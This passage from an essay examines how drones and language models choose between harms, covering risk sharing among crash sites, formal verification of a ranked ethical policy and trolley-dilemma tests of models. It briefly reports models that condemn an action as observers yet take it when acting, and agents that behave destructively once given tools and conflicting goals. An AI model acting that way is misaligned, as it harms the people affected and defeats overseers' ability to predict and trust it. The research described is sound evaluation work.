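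Trying to minimise the chance that anyone dies also becomes less helpful, because at least one death is almost certain over 100 failures under either policy. The operator would have to count fatal accidents instead, which still favours A, even though ten more people would die under it.

The ethics commission used a similar argument for cars. It thought programming them to minimise the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which may injure a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be injured.

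The condition of equal benefit is important, and a drone fleet could easily fail it. If an unsteered drone were equally likely to come down at A or B, each person at the table would face a 5% risk and the gardener would face 20%. If the six regularly swapped places, sending every drone to B would lower everyone's average risk from 7.5% to 6.7%. But if the same person is always in the garden, that person's risk doubles to 40% while the risk to the other five drops to zero, so the gardener has good reason to reject the policy.

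A rule that minimises expected deaths will tend to send failing drones to thinly populated ground. Because drones fly the same routes every day and people live in the same houses, the same few households beside a convenient field could carry the risk from deliveries to thousands of flats. If 20 drones a year came down beside one house, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a resident, the yearly risk to that household would be one in 500, even if every landing was the best choice available at the time.

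The European Commission's 2020 expert report on automated vehicles recommends reducing inequalities in how much harm different road users suffer relative to the time they spend on the road. Robinson and colleagues would apply this only to normal driving. A car that corrected for past inequalities during a crash might aim at someone because that person had chosen a safer form of transport.

The same division would suit drones. The operator could keep a running total of the risk to each neighbourhood, move routes when one area had borne too much, and limit each household's yearly risk. In an emergency, the software would minimise expected deaths among the sites within reach, regardless of that total. If likely counting errors made two sites too close to separate, it could choose the one with the lower risk to any single person.

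The Constitutional Court's ruling on hijacked airliners is still a problem for this argument from choosing in advance. The court overturned the law that allowed them to be shot down, even though that power might have lowered almost everyone's overall risk, since most people spend some time in aeroplanes and much more time on the ground. The commission said that its case was different because nobody could yet identify the victims, but nobody could identify the passengers either when parliament passed the law.

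A better distinction is the size of the risk. The law on airliners authorised the state to kill people who had almost no chance of surviving the attack, while a rule for failing drones distributes smaller risks among people who will usually be unharmed. The advance argument is therefore stronger when the risk at a site is 1% than when it is 40%, and weakest when the crash is certain to kill whoever is there. The garden, at 40%, falls uncomfortably in between, and someone who accepts the argument should send the drone there only if the gardener, too, was safer under the policy before the motor failed.

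## Can the rule be programmed, and can obedience to it be proved?

Once an operator has chosen a rule for crash sites, engineers have to turn it into a program, and a regulator will want evidence that the program follows it. Tests give some evidence, but they cover only the emergencies that somebody thought to try. If the rule is simple enough, researchers can prove that the program follows it in every situation the program can represent. They have already done this for simulated drones, though such a proof does not show that the rule itself is good.

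### A ranked list of harms

The main example is Ethan, an unmanned-aircraft program that a group at the University of Liverpool presented in 2013. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe it as a rational agent, a program that makes high-level decisions, such as which route to take, while ordinary control software handles the steering. Ethan stores "beliefs" (statements such as "the fuel is low"), goals, and a library of plans for reaching those goals.

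In normal flight, Ethan uses plans that programmers wrote in advance. The group assumed that these plans were ethical and followed the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. Ethan requests new routes from a separate planner only when no stored plan fits the situation or the one it has tried does not seem to be working. The planner lists the "ethical concerns" that each route might violate, such as hitting people or breaking a flying rule. Ethan then compares the lists using its ethical policy, in which people have already ranked the harms it should avoid. The group wrote the routes and their concerns by hand for each scenario instead of building a general planner.

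Under the general policy, harming people is the worst outcome, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Each phase of flight then needs its own more specific list, because the same movement can be harmless in one phase and dangerous in another. For example, moving ten metres to the left may hurt someone when the aircraft is on the ground, but probably not when it is in the air.

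To compare two plans, Ethan starts with the most serious concern that each one violates. The plan whose worst concern has the lower rank wins. If those ranks are equal, the plan that violates fewer concerns at that rank wins. If those numbers are also equal, Ethan moves down to the next rank. Plans that match at every rank count as equally ethical.

In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places to land. The table shows the concerns that each would violate, where rank 5 is the most serious.

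| Landing site | People (5) | Critical infrastructure (4) | Objects on the ground (3) | Low-flying rule (2) | Own aircraft (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Field with people | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Empty public road | – | yes | – | yes | – |

The field with people violates only two concerns, but one of them has rank 5, so that site comes last. The other two sites each violate one concern of rank 4. The field with power lines also violates a concern of rank 3 and the road does not, so Ethan lands on the road. Most people would probably agree with that choice, and anyone can check how Ethan reached it.

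### What the proofs covered

The Liverpool group used model checking, which proves that a program has a stated property by examining every state it can reach. Fisher and Dennis illustrate the method in *Verifiable Autonomy* with a program that picks a number from 1 to 4 and then moves it one step at a time until it reaches 2. A model checker follows the program from all four starting numbers, searching for a run that never reaches 2. It finds none, which proves that the program always reaches 2. The group's tool checked the agent program itself in this way, going back to every point where events could have gone differently and following the other branch.

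They applied it to a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air tell the drone to turn right, but the intruder keeps coming. Ethan has no other stored plan, so the planner supplies three:

- turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2);
- make an emergency landing, which risks breaking the low-flying rule (2), hitting objects on the ground (3) and hitting an aircraft (4);
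- return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (4).

Ethan turns left first. When the intruder matches that turn as well, Ethan returns to base.

The model checker covered every combination of the intruder appearing or disappearing and each plan succeeding or failing. The group proved four statements, one for each concern. For example, they proved that if Ethan chose a plan that risked hitting objects on the ground, every plan it had not yet tried risked either that or hitting an aircraft. Together, the four statements show that Ethan violates a concern only if the alternatives all violate one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

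This guarantee is weaker than Ethan's rule for comparing plans. Suppose the left turn has failed and only the landing and the return to base remain. Both risk hitting an aircraft. A program that chose the landing would satisfy all four statements, even though the landing raises two further concerns. Dennis and colleagues say that similar proofs can show that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

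Later proofs covered more combinations. *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, by Dennis and Slavkovik, explains that for one set of proofs the group replaced the planner with a component that attached concerns to plans at random, and the model checker worked through all the combinations. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe another set, which used a version of the fuel-low scenario with an empty field added. They checked every combination of available sites among the four and showed that the aircraft would land on a road only if it could not use an empty field.

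All these proofs concern what the agent does given its beliefs. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, write that the agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner has not noticed the people in a field, Ethan can land among them without breaking its policy. In a milder example, the intruder scenario, the planner listed no collision risk for the left turn, which failed to evade the intruder, but listed one for the return to base, which worked. The proofs still hold because they take the planner's lists as given.

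### A 1% risk counts the same as a 40% risk

Ethan's policy records whether a concern is at risk, but not how likely the harm is or how many people it would affect. These omissions matter a great deal when every site has somebody in it, but little when one is an empty road.

The previous section described site A, where the drone has a 10% chance of killing five people, and site B, where it has a 40% chance of killing one. This example adds site C, where the drone has a 1% chance of killing one person and is certain to damage a power line. The damage would cause only a short power cut and hurt nobody.

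Under the fuel-low ranks, all three sites violate the concern about people, so that concern doesn't distinguish between them. C also violates the concern about infrastructure, so it ranks last, while A and B tie. Over 100 such failures, always choosing C would cause about one death, compared with 40 at B and 50 at A. Choosing by this ranking would therefore cause at least 39 extra deaths to protect a power line, even though the software's policy ranks people above power lines.

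One fix is to ignore risks below a threshold. If the planner counted a risk to people only when the chance of a death exceeded 5%, site C would violate only the infrastructure concern and rank first. But A and B would still tie, and a site with a 4% chance of killing 200 people would count as harmless to people, even though the expected number of deaths is eight.

Dividing expected deaths into bands and giving each band its own rank would be a better repair. The policy would still be a short list that a model checker could handle, and C would beat both A and B. Someone would have to set the band boundaries, and two sites in the same band would still tie.

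The results also depend on how finely people divide the list, because Ethan counts concerns of equal rank. If electricity cables and telephone cables had separate entries, a pole carrying both would count twice, while five people at a picnic table would still count once.

The 2013 paper also assumes that the aircraft is in only one situation at a time and that its designers know all the situations in advance. If two situations overlap, their lists may not show how a concern from one compares with a concern from the other.

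### A policy printed in reverse

The code printed in the 2013 paper shows how a policy can go wrong. In a third scenario, the drone's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Turning left risks damaging the drone (rank 1) and the runway lights (2). Turning right risks damaging the drone (1) and hitting a member of the airport staff (3). Going straight on risks hitting a crewed aircraft crossing the runway (4). The paper reports that Ethan turns left, as its rule requires.

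In the code listing for this scenario, the ranks are reversed. Damage to the drone has rank 4, airport hardware 3, people 2 and the crewed aircraft 1. Since the rule treats higher numbers as worse, a program with those ranks would send the drone straight on towards the crewed aircraft. Its second choice would be to turn towards the staff member, and its last would be the correct one. This is probably a slip in the printed listing. The listing for the intruder scenario, which the group used in its proofs, has the ranks in the right order.

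If a real drone had the reversed policy, engineers could still prove that it never chose a plan when a better-ranked one was available, because the reversed list would define "better-ranked". The model checker would expose the mistake only if someone had specified the required behaviour separately, for example that the drone must never continue towards a crewed aircraft when it can turn left. So it matters who writes the statements that the engineers prove, and whether they base them on the program's own list or on an independent account of what the drone should do.

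The general and specific policies also disagree. The general policy treats damage to the drone as worse than damage to property, but both scenarios that mention damage to the drone rank it as the least serious harm, below damage to runway lights and power lines. The specific order better fits the principle that operators should sacrifice their own aircraft first. The same kind of proof would show obedience to either order.

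### Forbidding plans instead of ranking them

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a different design for armed drones, called an ethical governor. It is a separate module between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out. According to Dennis and Slavkovik, it gathers information about the situation and checks the attack against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The governor blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition or that no obligation requires. In one simulation, it stopped a drone from attacking soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property.

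Arkin's design can forbid every attack because an armed drone can hold its fire. But a failing drone will come down even if its software forbids every site within reach, so Ethan treats its concerns as limits it may break when every alternative is as bad or worse.

Once Arkin's governor has permitted an attack, it compares weapons and release points to find the combination that would do the least unintended damage. In another simulation it protected a hospital and a block of flats but accepted a possible death in a nearby taxi. Dennis and Slavkovik note that the governor's reasoning does not rest on a formal logical theory, so its conclusions are not correct by construction. They also point out that most work on machine ethics assumes, usually implicitly, that the software already has detailed and accurate information about the situation.

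Rankings and absolute rules can work together. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a short C program that ranks actions much as Ethan does but also allows absolute rules. The program rejects any action that breaks an absolute rule if some other action does not. For a drone, a ban on sorting people by age or sex could be absolute, while the other harms were ranked.

When two actions tie at every level, the program reports that its policy cannot decide, because an arbitrary choice would, according to the paper, give a false impression of certainty. A person or an additional rule could then break the tie. That would help with sites A and B if engineers found the tie while designing the drone, but much less if it arose with 40 seconds of flight left.

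### What should engineers prove?

If people disagree about the right answer to a dilemma, it is hard to specify what "ethical" software should do. One response is to ask the people affected by a policy to approve it, so that engineers only have to prove that the program follows the policy. Dennis and Fisher argue that approval is not enough, citing a simulated smart home that did not evacuate its occupants during a fire.

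The home's software used a version of the doctrine of double effect. It gave people's safety a value of +10 and switching on the lights a value of −1, to represent the electricity used. At night, people could not leave until the lights were on, so lighting the house and evacuating it had a total value of +9. But the doctrine also rules out harmful means. The software counted the electricity use as a harm and the lights as a means of escape, so it rejected the evacuation.

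Each line of this policy looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it without noticing the problem. The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a later consequence of having the lights on, so it would no longer count as a means of escape.

They recommend proving that the program applies its theory correctly, as in the proofs that Ethan obeys its ranking. They also recommend proving that it makes the right choice in cases where the answer is clear, such as always evacuating during a fire, by day or night. This second kind of check could also find the fault in the crash-site policy. Engineers could require that the drone never choose a site if another has less than a tenth of the expected deaths and would put nobody at greater risk. Site C has a fortieth of site B's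 expected deaths, so a program that used Ethan's ranking would fail this check.

Such checks can show that a policy is wrong but not that it is right, because they cover only the cases that people include and agree on. A close choice between A and B may have no agreed answer to check the policy against.

### Adding numbers and probabilities

Some of the same researchers have built systems that use more information. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a robot that could stop people from falling into a hole. Its software simulated each possible move and scored the outcome for each person: 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in. Because the software added the scores, it could tell five victims from one, which Ethan's policy cannot do.

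The team modelled this on a grid of 25 squares with two people and a hole in the middle. They proved that whenever the robot detected that a person was in danger and had a safe path to that person, the person did not fall in. They also used a second tool to calculate probabilities, and found that one of the two people never fell in. In earlier experiments with small physical robots playing the people, the rescuing robot had saved at least one of them in only about 58% of runs. Dennis and Slavkovik attribute much of the difference between the calculations and the experiments to the model's simplified surroundings. Proofs about a drone would have the same weakness if the model left out wind, for example.

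Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, note that earlier methods for ranking plans, including the Liverpool group's, assume that each action has a predictable result. Their own method assesses a decision as if looking back from each of its possible outcomes. A bad outcome counts against an action if another action could have avoided it and was less likely to do that kind of harm. The software then chooses the action least likely to lead to an outcome that counts against it.

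If the only duty were not to kill anyone, this method would choose site C, because choosing either of the other two is more likely to cause a death. Without C, it would choose A over B, as would the rule that minimises the chance that anyone dies. If the policy also included a duty to protect power lines, people would have to decide how the two duties compare. Kolker and colleagues present this as a planning method and prove nothing about a drone.

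*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) applies model checking directly to the dilemma of a drone over a football match with only a few seconds of battery left. The drone can crash into the stadium or climb above 500 feet and hit a small passenger aircraft. Model checking tests which actions the chosen principles allow, and when a required property fails, it produces a sequence of events that shows engineers why. It might be more useful to prove that the drone always turns back while it has enough charge to reach empty ground, so that the dilemma never arises.

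In June 2026, a group of specialists including Dennis and Fisher still described the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues explain in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) that systems built from explicit rules are often easier to verify, while those that learn from data usually cope better with large and complicated tasks. A drone that has to recognise people and choose between sites needs both kinds of system.

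A language model that advises on landing sites is far too large for the kind of proof the Liverpool group produced. Drechsler and Plump call it unrealistic to verify the inner workings of such models with current techniques, and suggest verifying the smaller components around them. On a drone, a language model could list the dangers at each site, and a short, verified program could apply the ranking. The proof would cover only that program, so engineers would still have to test how often the language model fails to list someone on the ground.

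## What do trolley dilemmas show about a machine's ethics?

Engineers cannot prove how a language model will choose, so they have to test it. Many researchers have done this by giving models trolley cases, a method that grew out of surveys of people. The models' answers are easier to collect than to interpret as evidence about the machine.

### From the Moral Machine to language models

The best-known of those surveys is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The scenes varied nine features: whether the victims were people or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to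 hit them. Visitors saw many combinations of these features, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, using about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in many Asian countries.

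The survey's participants were volunteers, not a representative sample, and they knew things about the victims that a real car or drone would not. The survey recorded people's preferences, which do not settle what a machine ought to do. The German ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected choosing victims by age, one of the survey's three strongest preferences. The survey also did not cover how people would judge a machine after it had made the choice.

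In 2024 Kazuhiro Takemoto put trolley dilemmas to four language models and found that their preferences broadly resembled people's but were often more extreme. Researchers need more evidence before treating a model's answers to a preference survey as signs of a lasting trait.

### What does a forced choice measure?

Researchers look most often for utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall, with everyone counting equally. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, gave far more utilitarian answers to trolley cases than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. They asked whether more logical models might be moving towards utilitarianism.

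In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated their test on four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and the newer reasoning models o3 and o3-mini. The original prompt named the trolley problem, included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or a no. Another version described the scene without naming the problem. Himmelreich also used both kinds of prompt for Thomson's footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge. The table shows how many of each model's 100 answers to each prompt endorsed sacrificing the one person.

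| Model | Lever, named | Lever, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

On the original prompt, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear verdict in 69% of its answers, which makes it look opposed to pulling the lever. When the prompt described the scene, all its answers were yes. Himmelreich concludes that the request for personal advice had triggered a safety refusal, not a moral judgement. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, answered yes every time on both lever prompts, so the lever case doesn't support the idea that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. The footbridge case gives that idea some support, because the reasoning models endorsed pushing more often than the others when the prompt described the scene.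 On the original prompt, however, o3-mini refused 86% of the time and o3 55%.

A model can also answer "yes" for reasons unrelated to the dilemma. GPT-4o-mini kept answering "yes" to the lever question even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". Based on the first prompt alone, it would have seemed the most consistent utilitarian of the four models.

In another prompt, Himmelreich asked whether the act was "morally permissible". GPT-4o-mini approved of pushing the man in 92% of its answers, although it almost never advised the user to push him. Someone can consistently think that an act is permissible and still not recommend it, so these are different questions, although Himmelreich treats them as the same. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test that separates such questions by asking a model whether reporting someone is right, whether people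 do it, and whether the model would do it.

Even a sincere and stable "yes" would be weak evidence of utilitarianism. A utilitarian has to care about everyone impartially, and psychologists have found that trolley cases measure this poorly in people. As Himmelreich notes, citing Guy Kahane and colleagues, willingness to sacrifice the one person may go with self-centred or even antisocial attitudes. Someone who minds killing less than most people will push the man off the bridge without any special concern for the five.

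The same doubt applies to a drone. Software that steers towards one person instead of five might be counting lives, or its designers might have given it a low penalty for hitting anyone. A better test of impartial concern would give the software the option of wrecking its own aircraft to protect a stranger.

### Does the answer survive rewording?

If a model has a moral view, its answer should not change when a scenario is altered in ways that do not affect the moral facts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this on 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each had to decide whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

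Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the stories. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that all of them kept the original conflict. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is hardly more than chance, since the models disagreed with themselves 4% to 13% of the time when they saw the same story again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the trivial edits but changed with the point of view.

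Some of that effect may come from how the question was asked, because the retold versions also dropped the forum's vocabulary and came with different instructions. The instructions mattered even more than the story. In a further test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model had to explain itself before giving a verdict, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were any instructions. A model gave the same verdict under all three arrangements in only 35.7% of cases.

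These were quarrels between friends and relatives, not choices about who dies, so the percentages do not apply to crash sites. The finding about instructions probably matters more for drones than the one about storytelling, because nobody narrates an emergency to a landing system, but every drone in a fleet uses the instructions an engineer wrote. A fleet instructed to choose a site and then give a reason may choose differently from one instructed to give the reason first.

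A model's answers can change even when the wording of the prompt stays the same. GPT-4o's answer to the original lever prompt was yes 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later. The model version was the same, so Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or some other part of the system around the model.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), a team at Google DeepMind, trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to answer more consistently and found that this was not enough. They used 156 conflicts of duty from classic novels, after a logic program had checked that a character could fulfil either duty but not both. The model wrote eight arguments about each conflict, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged better. The team hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better.

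On a separate set of difficult dilemmas, the trained model was less likely to change its verdict when the two options swapped places. The rate of such flips fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. Its advice also became more direct, with many more uses of "must" and "should". But its judgement was no better:

- It sided with whoever was telling the story, whichever party that was, in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before.
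- It accepted a user's slanted description of a problem more often, in 7.5% of cases instead of 5.2%.
- When it had to pick the moral of a fable from five options, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

Larger models may respond differently to this training, but the distinction holds for any system. The Liverpool group's reversed ranking, for example, would be consistent but wrong every time. Unstable answers are good evidence that a test has not found a settled moral view, but even when the answers are stable, someone still has to judge whether they are right.

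### Does the answer predict what the system does?

A drone's software acts repeatedly in flight rather than answering questionnaires. In *TPvG*, Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) compared a single question with a series of decisions, using a dilemma in which the model could keep money or spend it to reduce another person's electric shocks. The test was entirely in text, so nobody received real shocks.

When asked once what they would do, 11 models gave up nearly everything to protect the other person, keeping £0.36 on average. When they chose how much to spend one trial at a time, they kept £7.28. GPT-4o kept nothing in the first format and £8.14 in the second. Adding descriptions of how the person's hand jerked brought the average down to £4.86. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-Max kept nothing under any format, so the gap, though common, did not appear in every model.

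When the format changed, the question also changed from what the model would do to how much it would spend, which may explain part of the difference. But a tester who had asked only the single question would have seen 11 systems that appeared nearly selfless.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes how a language model can call an action wrong as an observer and then take that action when it is in the situation itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models that score well on tests of moral judgement can act destructively once they have tools and conflicting goals.

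*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that people's answers to trolley-like dilemmas also do not predict what they do in real ones. In the best-known experiment, which Dries Bostyn and colleagues published in 2018, participants believed that five mice would get a painful shock unless they pressed a button to shock one mouse instead. Their answers to written dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed it.

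Landing software may act differently from how it answers written dilemmas for an ordinary reason. GPT-5 once chose to land on a highway in a simulated city, though it might well have said no if asked in writing whether a drone should endanger drivers to avoid clutter. Its choice depended on how it read a camera image and how its instructions were worded, and a written dilemma doesn't test either of these.

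### When is it better to refuse the dilemma?

Trolley cases have only two options because philosophers write them that way. Real emergencies often have more, and a system that always accepts the two it is given may miss the best one. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two more options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept part of what each side wanted. The other changed the terms of the problem, for instance by bringing in someone the original story had left out. About half the dilemmas came from film plots and the rest from situations an AI system might face at work.

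Choi and colleagues gave human participants and 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families dilemmas with options beyond the original two, including a compromise. Both groups often chose an added option, and the compromise was usually the most popular choice. So a two-option test can make people and models look more committed to one side than they are. Choi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ezio Di Nucci that added the third option from Thomson's later argument, turning the trolley onto oneself. People were then much less willing to turn it onto the one person.

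The models' choices also varied with who had written the new options. People chose a new option about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written it. The models chose one 41% of the time when a person had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. This suggests that the models were responding partly to how an option was written. It does not prove that they favour machine-written text, because the human-written and GPT-5-written options were for different dilemmas.

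Choi and colleagues also had models write their own alternatives. When judges compared human answers with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B, they generally preferred the models' alternatives, but the better-constructed ones tended to be less practical. That weakness would matter a great deal in flight, where a third option is useless if the drone can't carry it out. In the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, people and models rarely chose either kind of alternative.

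Finding another option is different from declining to answer. A chatbot that will not say whether to push a man off a bridge does no harm, and refusing may be sensible if the user is treating a serious decision as a quiz. A failing drone must come down somewhere, so it should search for a third site and, if there is none, apply a rule that people set beforehand. An armed drone can usually hold its fire, so a test that forces it to pick one of two targets leaves out what may be the right answer.

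### Why keep using such tests?

Trolley dilemmas can reveal priorities in a drone's software that ordinary cases hide. A drone that can reach an empty field will choose it whether its software values people above power lines or power lines above people. The ranking affects the choice only when the software has to give something up. The Liverpool group's ranking seemed sensible until a choice among three occupied sites showed that it could put a power line before people. Some philosophers would still abandon these dilemmas, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that trolley problems about cars offer nothing new to ethical theory or to the programming of vehicles. This may be right about theory, but it is too strong about programming.

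Dilemmas work well for testing a machine that follows explicit rules, because an engineer who sees a bad answer can trace it to a line in the policy and change it. With a language model, a bad answer shows that something is wrong but not where, and the model may not answer as well on the next prompt after giving a good answer. The tests are therefore more useful for finding faults than for certifying that a model is ethical.

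Testing a model on trolley dilemmas also takes few resources. Himmelreich's comparison of prompts needed only 100 answers for each combination of model, dilemma and wording, or 3,200 in all. A company could run such a set every night and after each software update. Himmelreich discovered the sudden change in GPT-4o's answers only because he happened to run the same prompt twice.

Better tests might also show that models reason about ethics better than their current scores suggest. MoReBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) built on moral dilemmas, scores a model's analysis against lists of considerations that philosophers wrote. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that models' low scores on it are misleading because nobody covers every consideration in a single essay. When they asked models to write the lists instead, those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6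 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the philosophers had included. The same models' essays had scored about 70%.

This is good evidence that models know which considerations matter. It is weaker evidence of how well they weigh those considerations, which is the hard part of choosing between two occupied crash sites. The measure also does little to separate strong models from weak ones. Mistral 7B, a small early model, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

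### DARPA's attempt to score military ethics

The most ambitious attempt to turn dilemmas into a test for machines is a military programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), a call for proposals, sets out plans to score how ethically difficult a given military scenario is and how ready a given autonomous weapon is to act ethically in it. The programme does not build weapons itself.

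The readiness scores are modelled on the scales engineers use to rate how close a technology is to being ready for use. Contractors must break down each of the Defense Department's five principles for AI (that it be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into behaviour that a simulator can measure. Later scenarios would include lawful orders that create dilemmas, such as when a target is close to civilians.

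DARPA also set targets for the benchmark itself. It should be able to score 80% of test scenarios after the first year and 95% after the second, and its repeatability should reach 68% and then 95%. The call defines repeatability as how often the benchmark returns the correct level, but its worked example counts how often slightly different versions of a scenario get the same score. A benchmark could give every version the same wrong score, so the two measures are different, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found with their model.

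In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

The most detailed public result so far probably comes from Kitware's contract, which the company valued at $3.9 million (Kitware, 2024). *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) does not name ASIMOV, but it uses the programme's readiness levels and five principles, DARPA paid for the research, and several of the researchers work at Kitware. They broke the principles down into 135 measurable behaviours and tested a simulated quadcopter that searches for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and reports them.

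Diller and colleagues ran 215 versions of the mission, varying the direction of approach, how well hidden the target was, and how many civilians were nearby and how close. The drone was good at recognising targets and civilians and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets that were close to bystanders, even in the easy scenarios. They conclude that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be.

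The benchmark was useful because an ordinary test of mission success would have missed this failure. But the failure was a basic one. The paper's conditions for engaging a target concern how confident and consistent the drone's identification is, and none mentions bystanders. The benchmark had found a missing rule, which is easier than judging a hard choice.

One weakness of the paper's scoring is that much of what it calls ethical difficulty is difficulty in seeing. In its example, rain, fog, altitude and distance from midday all make a scenario more difficult, but a scene with a bystander in clear sunlight can be morally harder than one with an empty road in fog. DARPA's call says the aim is to measure how weapons reason about ethics, not how well they detect objects.

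The other weakness is that failing an easy check can raise a system's score. Suppose a drone passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. Its score is 30, the lowest difficulty among the checks it passed, because a series of passes certifies it only up to the easiest one. If it fails the first check and passes the other two, its score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure shows the failure by falling from 100% to 67%, but an official who compared only the scores would prefer the worse performance.

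Combining several ethical measures into one number raises a further problem. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) examines ways to set the weights automatically. The three researchers are from UNSW, which holds a contract under the same programme, and the Defense Department partly funded their work. They invented two types of scenario for an autonomous weapon and gave each an average score for protecting its own forces and another for proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians. A higher total means the scenario is more suitable for the weapon.

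| | Protecting own forces | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Scenario 2 | 8 | 10 |

With a weight of 0.54 on protecting the force and 0.46 on the other criterion, Scenario 1 scores 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94 and Scenario 2 scores 8.92, so the weapon looks better suited to Scenario 1. Another method gives weights of 0.07 and 0.93, which change the scores to 4.77 and 9.86. Scenario 2 scores higher whenever the weight on protecting the force is below 6/13, or about 46%.

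None of these methods directly measures which value matters more. The first weights an attribute by how much its scores vary across simulated situations. Akay and colleagues give the example of casualties that are high in every scenario. Because they hardly vary, they would count for less, although a commander might think they should count for more. The method that favoured Scenario 2 gives more weight to whichever attribute departs most from a human expert's expectations. The researchers assume that people have already built the importance of each value into the scores, but the weights were supposed to express that moral judgement.

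Less is public about the other contractors. CoVar represents scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts. Its chief technology officer told Intelligent CIO North America that the company was defining "a new mathematics of ethics". Duality AI (2025) says the CoVar and Kitware teams both use its Falcon simulator. Outside the programme, researchers have begun testing language models directly on military decisions, as in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) and Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026).

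DARPA planned ASIMOV as two 12-month phases, so contracts awarded in late 2024 would run until about the end of 2026. By then the programme's public output consisted of research papers, prototypes and simulators. DARPA's page, *ASIMOV*, lists aims but no results, and the agency does not appear to have announced a finished benchmark or said whether the second phase went ahead.

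## Is choosing a military target a trolley problem?

DARPA wants to score how autonomous weapons handle lawful orders to attack targets near civilians. Such an order resembles a trolley case, with the civilians in place of the man on the side track. But the driver in a trolley case already knows who is on each track and what will happen to them. Before a strike, somebody has to find out what the target is, who is near it and whether the attack can wait. Much of the law on attacks concerns how carefully people do this.

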